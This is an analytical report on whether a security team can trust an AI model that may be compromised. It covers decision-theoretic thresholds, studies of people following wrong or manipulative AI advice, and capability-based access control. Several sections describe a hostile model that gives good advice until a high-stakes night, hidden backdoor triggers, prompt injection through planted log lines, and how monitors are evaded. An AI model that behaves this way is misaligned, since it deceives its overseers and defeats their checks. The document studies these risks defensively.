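The team in the network example is less likely to know the model's exact bias than to think that the model is probably sound but might be hostile. Take a single question with two equally likely answers: is this server infected or clean? Working alone, the team is right 70% of the time. An honest model is right 95% of the time, and a compromised one always gives the wrong answer. If p is the chance that the model is compromised, a team that follows it is right with probability

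0.95 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 0.95(1 − p)

Following the model beats working alone if 0.95(1 − p) is greater than 0.70, that is, when p is below about 26%.

Combining the team's judgment with the model's doesn't change this limit, as long as their mistakes are independent. The choice between them only matters when they disagree, and then the team should side with whichever is right more often, which is the model if p is below 26%.

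The limit depends heavily on what the team can do without the model:

| Team's accuracy alone | Following pays if the chance of compromise is below |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 47% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% |

If the team's skills fade because the model does most of the work, the team moves up this table. It then has reason to follow a model it would once have rejected, even though the model is no safer than before.

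The 26% limit assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving an infected server connected is ten times as bad as isolating a clean one. The team should then leave a server connected only if the chance of infection is below 1 in 11. The model's report that a server is clean is enough by itself only if the chance that the model is compromised is below about 4%. If the analyst has also checked the server and judged it clean, that limit rises to about 15%.

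Unlike honest error, the risk of compromise also doesn't average out over many decisions. If p is 25% and the team follows the model on a hundred alerts in one night, the expected number of right answers is 71, but the team will actually get about 95 if the model is honest and none if it isn't.

### Doing the opposite

If the chance of compromise were 80%, the team might consider doing the opposite of whatever the model recommends. If the model misled the team every time it was compromised, this strategy would be right 81% of the time.

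But an enemy who expected the team to do the opposite of its advice would sometimes tell the truth. In this example, if a compromised model told the truth at random in about 14% of cases, the team would be right 70% of the time by doing the opposite, which is no better than it does alone. If the model told the truth slightly more often, doing the opposite would be worse than ignoring it.

Crawford gives the general argument. If an enemy's message contained useful information, the listener would use it to do better. Since the two sides' interests are opposed, the enemy would then do worse than if it had sent a message with no information. In *equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the listener therefore ignores the message.

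Crawford takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights campfires along it. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff, chooses Huarong Road and is caught. Believing an enemy's signals can be as bad a mistake as disbelieving them. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans, believing the deception, put too much of their defense at Calais.

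In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003), lies can succeed because some players are not fully rational, and rational players can sometimes exploit those players without being fooled themselves. A team that always does the opposite of what the model recommends could be exploited in the same way as a team that always obeys it.

### An enemy who tells the truth for now

If the team learns each morning which servers were infected, it can stop listening to a model it catches lying. An enemy then has a reason to be honest for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The other person can build a reputation by providing accurate information and useful services, and Sobel describes when exploiting that reputation is worthwhile.

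A simplified version shows how the timing depends on the stakes. Suppose the team follows the model until its first lie and works alone from then on, with a 30% chance of error. We can measure the expected damage from a decision as its stakes times the chance that the team gets it wrong. If tonight's stakes are v₁ and tomorrow's are v₂, the enemy's choices are:

- Lie tonight and be ignored tomorrow: v₁ + 0.3v₂
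- Tell the truth tonight and lie tomorrow: v₂

Waiting does more damage if v₂ is greater than v₁/0.7, that is, if tomorrow's stakes are more than about 43% higher than tonight's. Suppose there are thirty ordinary nights with stakes of 1, followed by a payroll night with stakes of 100. Lying on the first night does expected damage of 39.7, while waiting for payroll night does 100, so a model working against the team would give it excellent advice for a month.

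*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analyzes the same problem for double agents and broken codes. Each use risks exposing them, so their owner must decide whether to use them now or save them for something more important. An adversary can also gain by hiding what it knows. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who holds back information for a while to appear ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly.

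### A good record as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is compromised once the team has seen its record:

P(compromised | record) = p × P(record | compromised) / [p × P(record | compromised) + (1 − p) × P(record | honest)]

If a compromised model would have been as likely as an honest one to produce the same record, the two probabilities cancel and the probability that the model is compromised stays at p. A team that began with a 10% suspicion should then still have a 10% suspicion after a year of good advice, because the record is evidence of the model's competence but not of its loyalty.

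A careful enemy would make some harmless mistakes so that its record matched an honest model's. An honest model that is right 95% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting forty alerts in a row right. If a compromised model would answer every alert correctly while it waited to deceive the team, a perfect score on forty alerts should raise the team's suspicion from 10% to 46%.

A clean record is evidence of loyalty if a compromised model can't imitate an honest one perfectly. Suppose a compromised model has a 2% chance on each alert of behaving in a way that reveals it is compromised, and an honest model never behaves that way. After a hundred alerts without such behavior, the team's estimate of the probability that the model is compromised should fall from 10% to about 1.5%.

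However, this is evidence only against the kinds of compromise that would have shown. If the initial 10% suspicion consists of an 8% chance of an enemy that slips in this way and a 2% chance of one that never slips, the suspicion after the same hundred alerts should be 3.3%. A longer record can't bring it below about 2.2%, because an enemy that never slips would produce the same record as an uncompromised model.

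Honest mistakes also make lies harder to detect. In the simplified example above, a single lie exposes the enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to advisers whose private information is imperfect. The public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake, so opportunistic advisers can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

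Suppose an honest model is wrong on 5% of alerts, and a compromised one lies often enough to be wrong on 10%. One wrong answer should raise the team's suspicion from 10% to only 18%, and thirteen right answers would bring it back to 10%. If the model kept lying at this rate, the team would need to learn the true answer for about two hundred alerts, on average, before its suspicion rose from 10% to 90%. At eight investigations a night, that would take nearly four weeks, and the enemy could make it take longer by lying less often.

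An enemy that lies loses some of its advantage even under imperfect monitoring. *Dynamic Deception*, a game-theoretic study of how an informed player exploits a secret, finds that the player gradually gives the secret away, but the expected time until it is fully revealed is infinite. Deception also has diminishing returns, so the deceiver gets much of the benefit early.

An enemy that imitates a loyal adviser by telling the truth also gives up the damage it could have done by lying. On an ordinary night, that damage is small. On payroll night, when the stakes are 100, the enemy in the two-night example would tell the truth only if it expected a later chance worth at least 143. One right answer on such a night can therefore be better evidence of loyalty than hundreds of right answers about unimportant laptops. If the model detects that it is being tested, passing the test is hardly evidence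 at all.

The company can give an enemy less reason to wait by keeping the stakes of each decision roughly equal. In the simplified example, an enemy would then do the most damage by lying on the first night. That would expose it, and the company would suffer only one ordinary mistake. The company can also make lying itself costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers two sources of such costs, audits and the expense of falsifying evidence. These costs would deter many small lies, but perhaps not a lie on payroll night, when the enemy has the most to gain.

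### Why free advice can still hurt

A well-known theorem seems to imply that the team should always listen to the adviser. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

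The argument is simple. Whatever the team could do before hearing the model, it can still do afterwards. For each possible message, it can choose the best action given that message, and the average result can't be worse than the result of choosing one action in advance:

average over messages of [value of the best action given the message] ≥ value of the best action chosen in advance

Following the model can improve accuracy even if the model may be an enemy. Suppose an ideal reasoner is right 70% of the time on its own. If the probability p that the model is an enemy is 10%, the reasoner follows the model and raises its own accuracy to 85.5%. If p is 40%, following the model would lower the reasoner's accuracy to 57%, so it ignores the model and stays at 70%.

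But the theorem calculates these averages with the decision maker's own probabilities, so it guarantees only that listening will look worthwhile to the decision maker. Suppose the team thinks the chance of compromise is 5%, but 40% of models like this one are in fact compromised. The team follows the advice, expecting to be right about 90% of the time. On average it is right 57% of the time, 13 percentage points less than without the model.

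Overestimating the chance that the adviser is an enemy does less harm than underestimating it, measured against having no adviser. A team that puts the chance at 40% when it is really 2% will ignore advice that would have made it right 93% of the time, but its accuracy stays at 70%, the same as with no adviser. Listening is dangerous when the team is not suspicious enough, and an enemy who behaves well at first is trying to lower the team's suspicion.

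Wheeler defends the principle and argues that its supposed exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning. For the security team, one drawback is the time it takes the analyst. Another is lost skill, if analysts investigate less because they expect the model to do it. If this lowers their accuracy from 70% to 60%, ignoring the model later won't bring them back to 70%.

The theorem also assumes that the decision to listen to the adviser doesn't affect the facts on which success depends. This assumption may fail if an intruder can choose which model to attack. The more the company relies on a model, the more an intruder gains by tampering with it, so the chance of compromise may rise after the team has calculated that following the model is safe.

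### Failures that are not strategic

Sobel's enemy has a goal, anticipates how the listener will react and waits for the right moment to mislead. An AI model may fail without doing any of this. A model that has learned to dismiss alerts too readily may do so as often on ordinary nights as on payroll night, so its past errors are a fair guide to its future ones.

The team can correct such a fault in ways that would fail against an enemy. If a model always rates severity 0.1 too high and doesn't react to the team's corrections, the team can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact severity, whereas Crawford and Sobel's adviser can convey only "minor" or "serious". Doing the opposite of what a model advises also works if the model is consistently wrong and doesn't react to being reversed.

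Training could still produce something like strategy even if the model has no foresight. Suppose a developer keeps training the model and rewards it when the team responds strongly. Once the team starts to subtract 0.1, versions that exaggerate more will earn more reward, so training will favor them. Each version may follow a fixed habit, but over several versions the adviser would react to the team's corrections.

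In tampering and prompt injection, someone outside the model plans the attack. A model with a hidden trigger that ordinary alerts never set off is quite close to the perfectly patient enemy in the calculation above.

Prompt injection fits the theory less well, because the calculations above treat the model as either honest or compromised throughout, and an injection can change that from one alert to the next. A model that has given honest advice for a year can start to mislead the team after reading a single line in tonight's log. If the intruder has a 1% chance each night of planting text that works, tonight's risk is at least 1%, even if the model's record is perfect.

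On ordinary nights, the team may not need to know whether the model is a patient enemy or just has a mild bad habit, since its advice is worth following either way. On payroll night the difference matters, and the team can't tell from the model's record which it is. To judge whether the chance of compromise is below the limit, the team needs other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model, who could have altered it, and who can write to the logs it reads.

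## How people respond to wrong or hostile advice

The calculations above assume that a team will rely on a model less once the team has reason to doubt it. Several research groups have tested whether people do this by giving them advisers that were deliberately wrong.

### Advisers that were right always, half the time or never

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans before analyzing the data. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

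The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, which was the test, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did the same task without learning the answers. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

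The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder for the model. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who got feedback. The table shows how many participants the model persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
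|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (participant unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (participant unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (participant sure and correct) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (participant sure and correct) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on a model that had been wrong, but without feedback, the model's record had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

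The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model was wrong in that conversation too. After four confirmed right answers, it talked two-thirds of the participants out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. When the model had the same record but participants got no feedback confirming it, only 38% were persuaded. Feedback protected people from a model that was wrong all along but made them more vulnerable to one that was right until the last question, like the patient enemy described in the previous section.

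Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer, instead of having a conversation with the model. In the final round, the line persuaded 17% of those who saw it, while conversations persuaded 42% of those who had them. Much of the model's influence therefore came from what it said in support of its answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults from an online recruitment service, and all of them got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before they had any record to judge it by, 83% switched to the model's answer and 50% to the human's. After four conversations, more than 90% switched to the model's answer if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time.

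### Why feedback matters so much

People can sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the third experiment, among participants who talked with the model and got no feedback, the model persuaded participants in 81% of the early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But participants who had heard four wrong answers were no harder to persuade in the final round. Without feedback, a disagreement alone did not show who was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

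The design also removed a clue that people often have outside the laboratory, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. The researchers chose the early questions so that every participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, and the model agreed with each participant on two of the four, whatever its quality. Outside the laboratory, an analyst who is right about 70% of servers would agree with an honest model that is right 95% of the time on about 68% of servers, but with a model that is always wrong on only 30%. To notice the difference, the analyst would have to judge each server before seeing the model's answer, and even then the comparison wouldn't expose a model that lies once a month.

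Many real decisions lack the quick, clear feedback of the first experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice take a long time to appear. A failed job application or business decision has many possible causes besides the advice, and some historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask a model about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors on their own.

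In the network example, the team would learn about false alarms much sooner than about omissions, which are the errors an intruder wants. If the model has a clean payroll server isolated, employees will complain within hours and somebody will find the mistake. If it leaves an infected server off the list, the team may not find out for months, or ever.

Feedback that an adviser was wrong doesn't show people why. In the first experiment, participants who had dealt with the always-wrong model used a seven-point scale to rate two explanations. On average, they rated the likelihood that the model had made honest errors at 5.7, and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. A security team that likewise couldn't distinguish the two might report a bug when it should be looking for an intruder.

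The same participants rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed its advice in the final round. If a company decides that a model is too risky to follow, telling analysts to be wary may not be enough to stop them from following it.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An analyst has little basis for judging a bare recommendation to isolate server 14, so companies usually want the model to give reasons as well. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how such reasons affect people's trust when the answer is wrong. They showed 205 people 40 answers each, 10 right and 30 wrong. Each answer came with a short explanation that a language model had written in a prescribed style, for example with citations and statistics or in a sympathetic tone. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the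 rating on.

Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. When they did, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near tie is partly due to the method. Someone who recognizes a wrong answer will probably credit their own knowledge, so that case falls outside the explanation group. The researchers had also already discarded the least convincing explanations, and they measured trust rather than decisions.

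People trusted wrong answers to easy questions much less than right ones (3.69 versus 4.98), but trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 versus 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 versus 4.98). These differences don't depend on the reasons participants gave. People seem to catch errors they can work out for themselves but miss errors about facts they would have to look up.

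People in the explanation study most trusted explanations that combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. A typical security recommendation, with its addresses, times and counts of failed logins, already resembles that style. Flattering explanations generally earned less trust, but Jones and colleagues found that models that opened a conversation with flattery were more likely to persuade. That result is a correlation, and flattery may work better in conversation than in a written explanation.

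### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An analyst can admit that they don't know and wake a colleague, rather than choose between the model's view and their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with an AI adviser rarely admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

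In one of the experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when there were no payments. In the later experiments, it lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the groups with no money at stake. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

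Financial incentives made people with the AI slightly more likely to decline questions. In three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. When the screen repeated these terms before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while paid participants without it declined 41%. At these rates, a person with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and a person without it about 3 cents.

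The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment the answer appeared automatically, and without payments the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right, in which case accepting its answer would also be more sensible. For the security team, the danger is that an analyst with a model's answer on the screen may decide unclear cases that they would otherwise have passed to someone else.

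### Warning people about the adviser

One remedy is to warn people that the adviser may be wrong or compromised. Jones and colleagues included a mild warning of this kind in the instructions for their experiments, telling participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asking them to think critically. Every group got this warning, so the results don't show how much it helped. But in the second experiment, 89% still went along with a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

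Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of warnings about AI advice and found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, countermeasures made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. The company could use this approach only for weaknesses it knows about, for example by marking advice that relies on log fields an outsider can write.

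A stronger warning tells people the adviser's motive. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and then estimated the value of the coins. They earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimate was accurate, while others were paid more when it was high. Some estimators whose advisers were paid more for high estimates saw a notice in large bold type explaining that incentive.

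The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. The estimators did not discount the advice enough.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) further examines two proposed reasons why advisers exaggerate more when the listener has been warned. They may expect the listener to discount their advice and exaggerate more to compensate, or they may feel that misleading someone who has been warned is fair. The second reason depends on a sense of guilt, which a language model may not have, but training could still lead a model to exaggerate for the first reason.

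Listeners have trouble discounting bad advice regardless of how the adviser reacts. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an unpublished test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. They first saw a suggestion that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that it came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a $100 prize. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

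Later experiments on disclosure disagree. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses two with better results. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, listeners got feedback and advisers could build reputations. In Church and Kuang's, listeners could have bad advisers punished. Cain and Banker object that these advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly a lie, whereas bad advice is usually easier to excuse. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect in another coin-jar experiment and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

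Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the objection fits the network example well because the team usually can't tell a lie from a mistake either. A warning about the adviser's motives is most useful to people who already have good feedback and will later find out whether it lied.

### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

A warning may work better if it appears next to the suspect advice. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or describing a worse hotel more warmly than a better one. A second model monitored the conversations, and in two of the five groups, an animated dog barked and displayed a warning whenever it detected manipulation.

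| Help given to participants | Steered recommendations they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference. It also cut the share of people who chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel from 50% to 13%. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rank the four kinds of help, but there was no evidence that forcing people to respond adds protection. This matters for any system that makes users stop and approve actions.

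Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got the effective warning flagged messages hardly more often than the group without help and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. A company that relies on its analysts to report suspicious advice may therefore receive no reports, even while the advice is influencing them.

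The experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show how many of the suggestions people would have accepted without manipulation. The monitor also looked for signs in the wording, such as flattery or lopsided praise. A neutral statement that server 14 is clean contains no such sign, even if it is false.

### Professionals, higher stakes and newer models

Most of these participants were students or people working through online platforms, and professionals might do better. Jones and colleagues found that people who claimed more expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, although only 3% of their self-ratings were "advanced". People who liked to think hard about problems resisted somewhat better.

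Recent studies of medical professionals are more encouraging, with one large exception. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. They resisted 92% of the model's wrong advice when they saw no support for it in the cited sources, but only 35% when at least one source seemed to support it. The citations may not explain the whole drop, because the physicians judged the sources themselves and may have been more inclined to see support for answers they had accepted. Still, a hostile model could attach a plausible source to every wrong recommendation. If a security team won't isolate a server until the model cites log entries, its analysts may also become less critical of recommendations that cite them.

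*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgment in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but this rate isn't comparable with the persuasion rates in the student experiments, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent, though it seems to have made them larger.

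The closest medical parallel to a compromised adviser comes from a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in that study, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Together, the medical results suggest professionals resist bad advice fairly well when they know enough about the case to judge it. None of these studies tested security analysts or a model that gave misleading advice only at selected moments.

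The low stakes are a fair objection to the student experiments. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, and only ten cents was at stake on the film questions. Since even ten cents made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, a threat to a payroll server would probably make an analyst more careful. But extra care helps only if the analyst has time to check the logs and knows which server to check.

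The models in these experiments are older than the ones companies use now, so the results overstate the problem of honest errors. Several stronger models often answered the film researchers' questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question.

Newer models are probably more dangerous as hostile advisers. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned the wrong answer it was supposed to defend in 4.6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Participants relied on a model less after seeing confirmed errors, and analysts will see few of these if a newer model is seldom wrong on ordinary nights.

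## Limiting what the model can do: capability security

Security engineers have always had to run programs they can't vouch for. To use a program without relying on its good behavior, they limit what it can access and check each request it makes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating AI models the same way. It argues that the software around a model must safely handle any request from the model, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

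Limiting what the model can do partly avoids the question of whether it is compromised, which the team can't answer from the model's record. If the model has no way to disconnect the payroll server, it can't do so on payroll night, even if it is compromised.

Defenses inside the model give weaker assurance because an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, on programming tasks where the material it read contained hidden instructions. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An intruder who can write to the company's logs can easily make a hundred attempts in a night.

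### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes two principles of this approach. *Least privilege* means that every program and user works with only the permissions the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object.

In the network example, the model needs permission to read logs and isolate laptops. Its account should not let it delete logs, create accounts or isolate servers, because it doesn't need to do any of these. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend listing what a program may do rather than what it may not. If somebody forgets to add a laptop to the list of machines the model may isolate, the model's request fails and the team soon notices, whereas nobody may notice that a new server is missing from a list of forbidden machines until the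 model disconnects it.

The reference monitor described earlier does this checking. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Narisetty and colleagues list Anderson's three requirements: every request must pass through the monitor, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

When the model sends a request to isolate laptop 212, the monitor checks the policy and either passes the request to the isolation tool or refuses it. A refused request does no harm, so the team doesn't need to prevent the model from sending requests that the policy forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against using a second language model as the monitor, because an attacker could manipulate that model too and nobody could prove that it would apply the policy consistently.

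### The confused deputy

Permissions can cause harm even if the program that holds them is honest. The classic example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what happened there with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run:

1. The compiler's home directory was called SYSX. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler recorded them in a file in SYSX called STAT.
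2. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
3. Users could also ask the compiler for debugging information and name a file to receive it.
4. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging information.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and let it overwrite the billing records.

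The compiler used its own right to change BILL on behalf of a user who had no such right. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it "serves two masters" and can't keep their authority separate. It should have used the user's permissions for the debugging file and its own only for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permissions to use. Engineers call this kind of permission *ambient authority*. It applies to whatever the program does, without the program having to invoke it for a particular purpose.

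Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

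A *capability* solves the problem by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. In a capability system, the compiler holds one ticket for STAT. A user who wants debugging information must hand over a ticket for the file that will receive it. A user without a ticket for BILL can't make the compiler write to that file by typing its name.

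The same mistake could happen on the company's network. Suppose the isolation tool accepts any machine's name and runs under the security team's account, which is allowed to isolate every machine. An intruder plants the payroll server's name in a log field where a laptop's name belongs, and the model copies it into a request. Because the team's account has the right to isolate the server, the tool disconnects it. With capabilities, each laptop alert would come with a ticket for isolating only that laptop. The model could choose whether to use the ticket, but it could not isolate the server by copying its name from a log, because the name would carry no permission.

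A model can still misuse the tickets it holds. Hardy's compiler could reliably use one ticket for statistics and another for debugging because its programmers had written separate code for each purpose. A language model reads everything as one stream of text, so a planted sentence may lead it to use the wrong ticket. A compromised model may also misuse a ticket deliberately. If it holds tickets for all the security staff's laptops, it can isolate all of those laptops at a critical moment. The team still has to decide how many tickets the model needs.

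### Checking each call an agent makes

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an outsider's text leads the agent to act with the authority of the person who assigned its task. They argue that the system should decide whether to allow an action at the moment the model calls a tool, considering both who granted the authority for the action and where the content that prompted it came from.

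Software for building agents often leaves out such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three common packages, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. (In the title, "capability" means access to a tool, not an unforgeable ticket.) All three packages let developers choose which tools a model gets, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy. With these defaults, an agent that has a tool for changing payout accounts can enter an attacker's account.

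Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, compares those values with a list that the operator has approved. In tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that learned why each earlier call had failed. It let all ten legitimate calls through. The prepared attempts had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number. A monitor is itself a trusted component, and its developers have a fair chance of finding such mistakes if it is small.

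This kind of monitor works regardless of how the model became compromised. A model with a hidden trigger and a sound model whose input includes a planted log line might both output a request to isolate the payroll server, and the monitor would block both requests. But the approved list must not come from the model, directly or indirectly. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule even to lists prepared long before the agent runs.

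Checking each call separately can also fail to enforce a limit on the total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each stays within the limit by buying one, but together they buy two. If the company runs two copies of its model and allows each to isolate ten laptops a night, an intruder who controls both can isolate twenty. The monitor therefore needs to keep a single count for both copies and update it in the same step that approves a request.

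### Biba's rule and the network

A fixed list of permissions stays the same regardless of what the model has just read. Biba's 1977 security framework accounts for this by ranking data and actions by *integrity*, meaning how well they are protected from improper influence. Narisetty and colleagues apply it to AI agents: a process that reads low-integrity data drops to that data's level, and a low-level process may not authorize a high-integrity action. The process can regain a higher level only through *endorsement*, in which a trusted party approves the untrusted information for that use.

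An intruder can write to some of the company's logs, so the model drops to a low integrity level as soon as it starts work. If isolating a laptop counted as a high-integrity action, the model could never do it alone. To let the model keep isolating laptops on its own, the company must class isolation as a low-integrity action and accept that an intruder may sometimes choose which laptops go offline. It might accept this risk for ordinary employees but not for the security staff, whose laptops it needs during an attack.

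| What the model tries to do | Monitor's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Allow | The job requires it |
| Isolate an ordinary employee's laptop | Allow, up to a nightly limit | A mistake costs little |
| Isolate a security analyst's laptop | Send for approval | It could hinder the defense |
| Isolate or reconnect a server | Send for approval | A mistake could stop payroll or help an intruder |
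| Delete logs or change the policy | Block | The job never requires it |
| Send the analyst a summary or recommendation | Allow | It changes nothing on the network by itself |

Biba's rule works best against prompt injection, where the bad influence comes in with the data. Purdue's lecture *Integrity* points out that a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read but can introduce bad information without reading any. Protecting integrity therefore requires some trust in the program itself. A model compromised by training or tampering could make a harmful request after reading only clean data, and nothing in that data would lower its integrity level.

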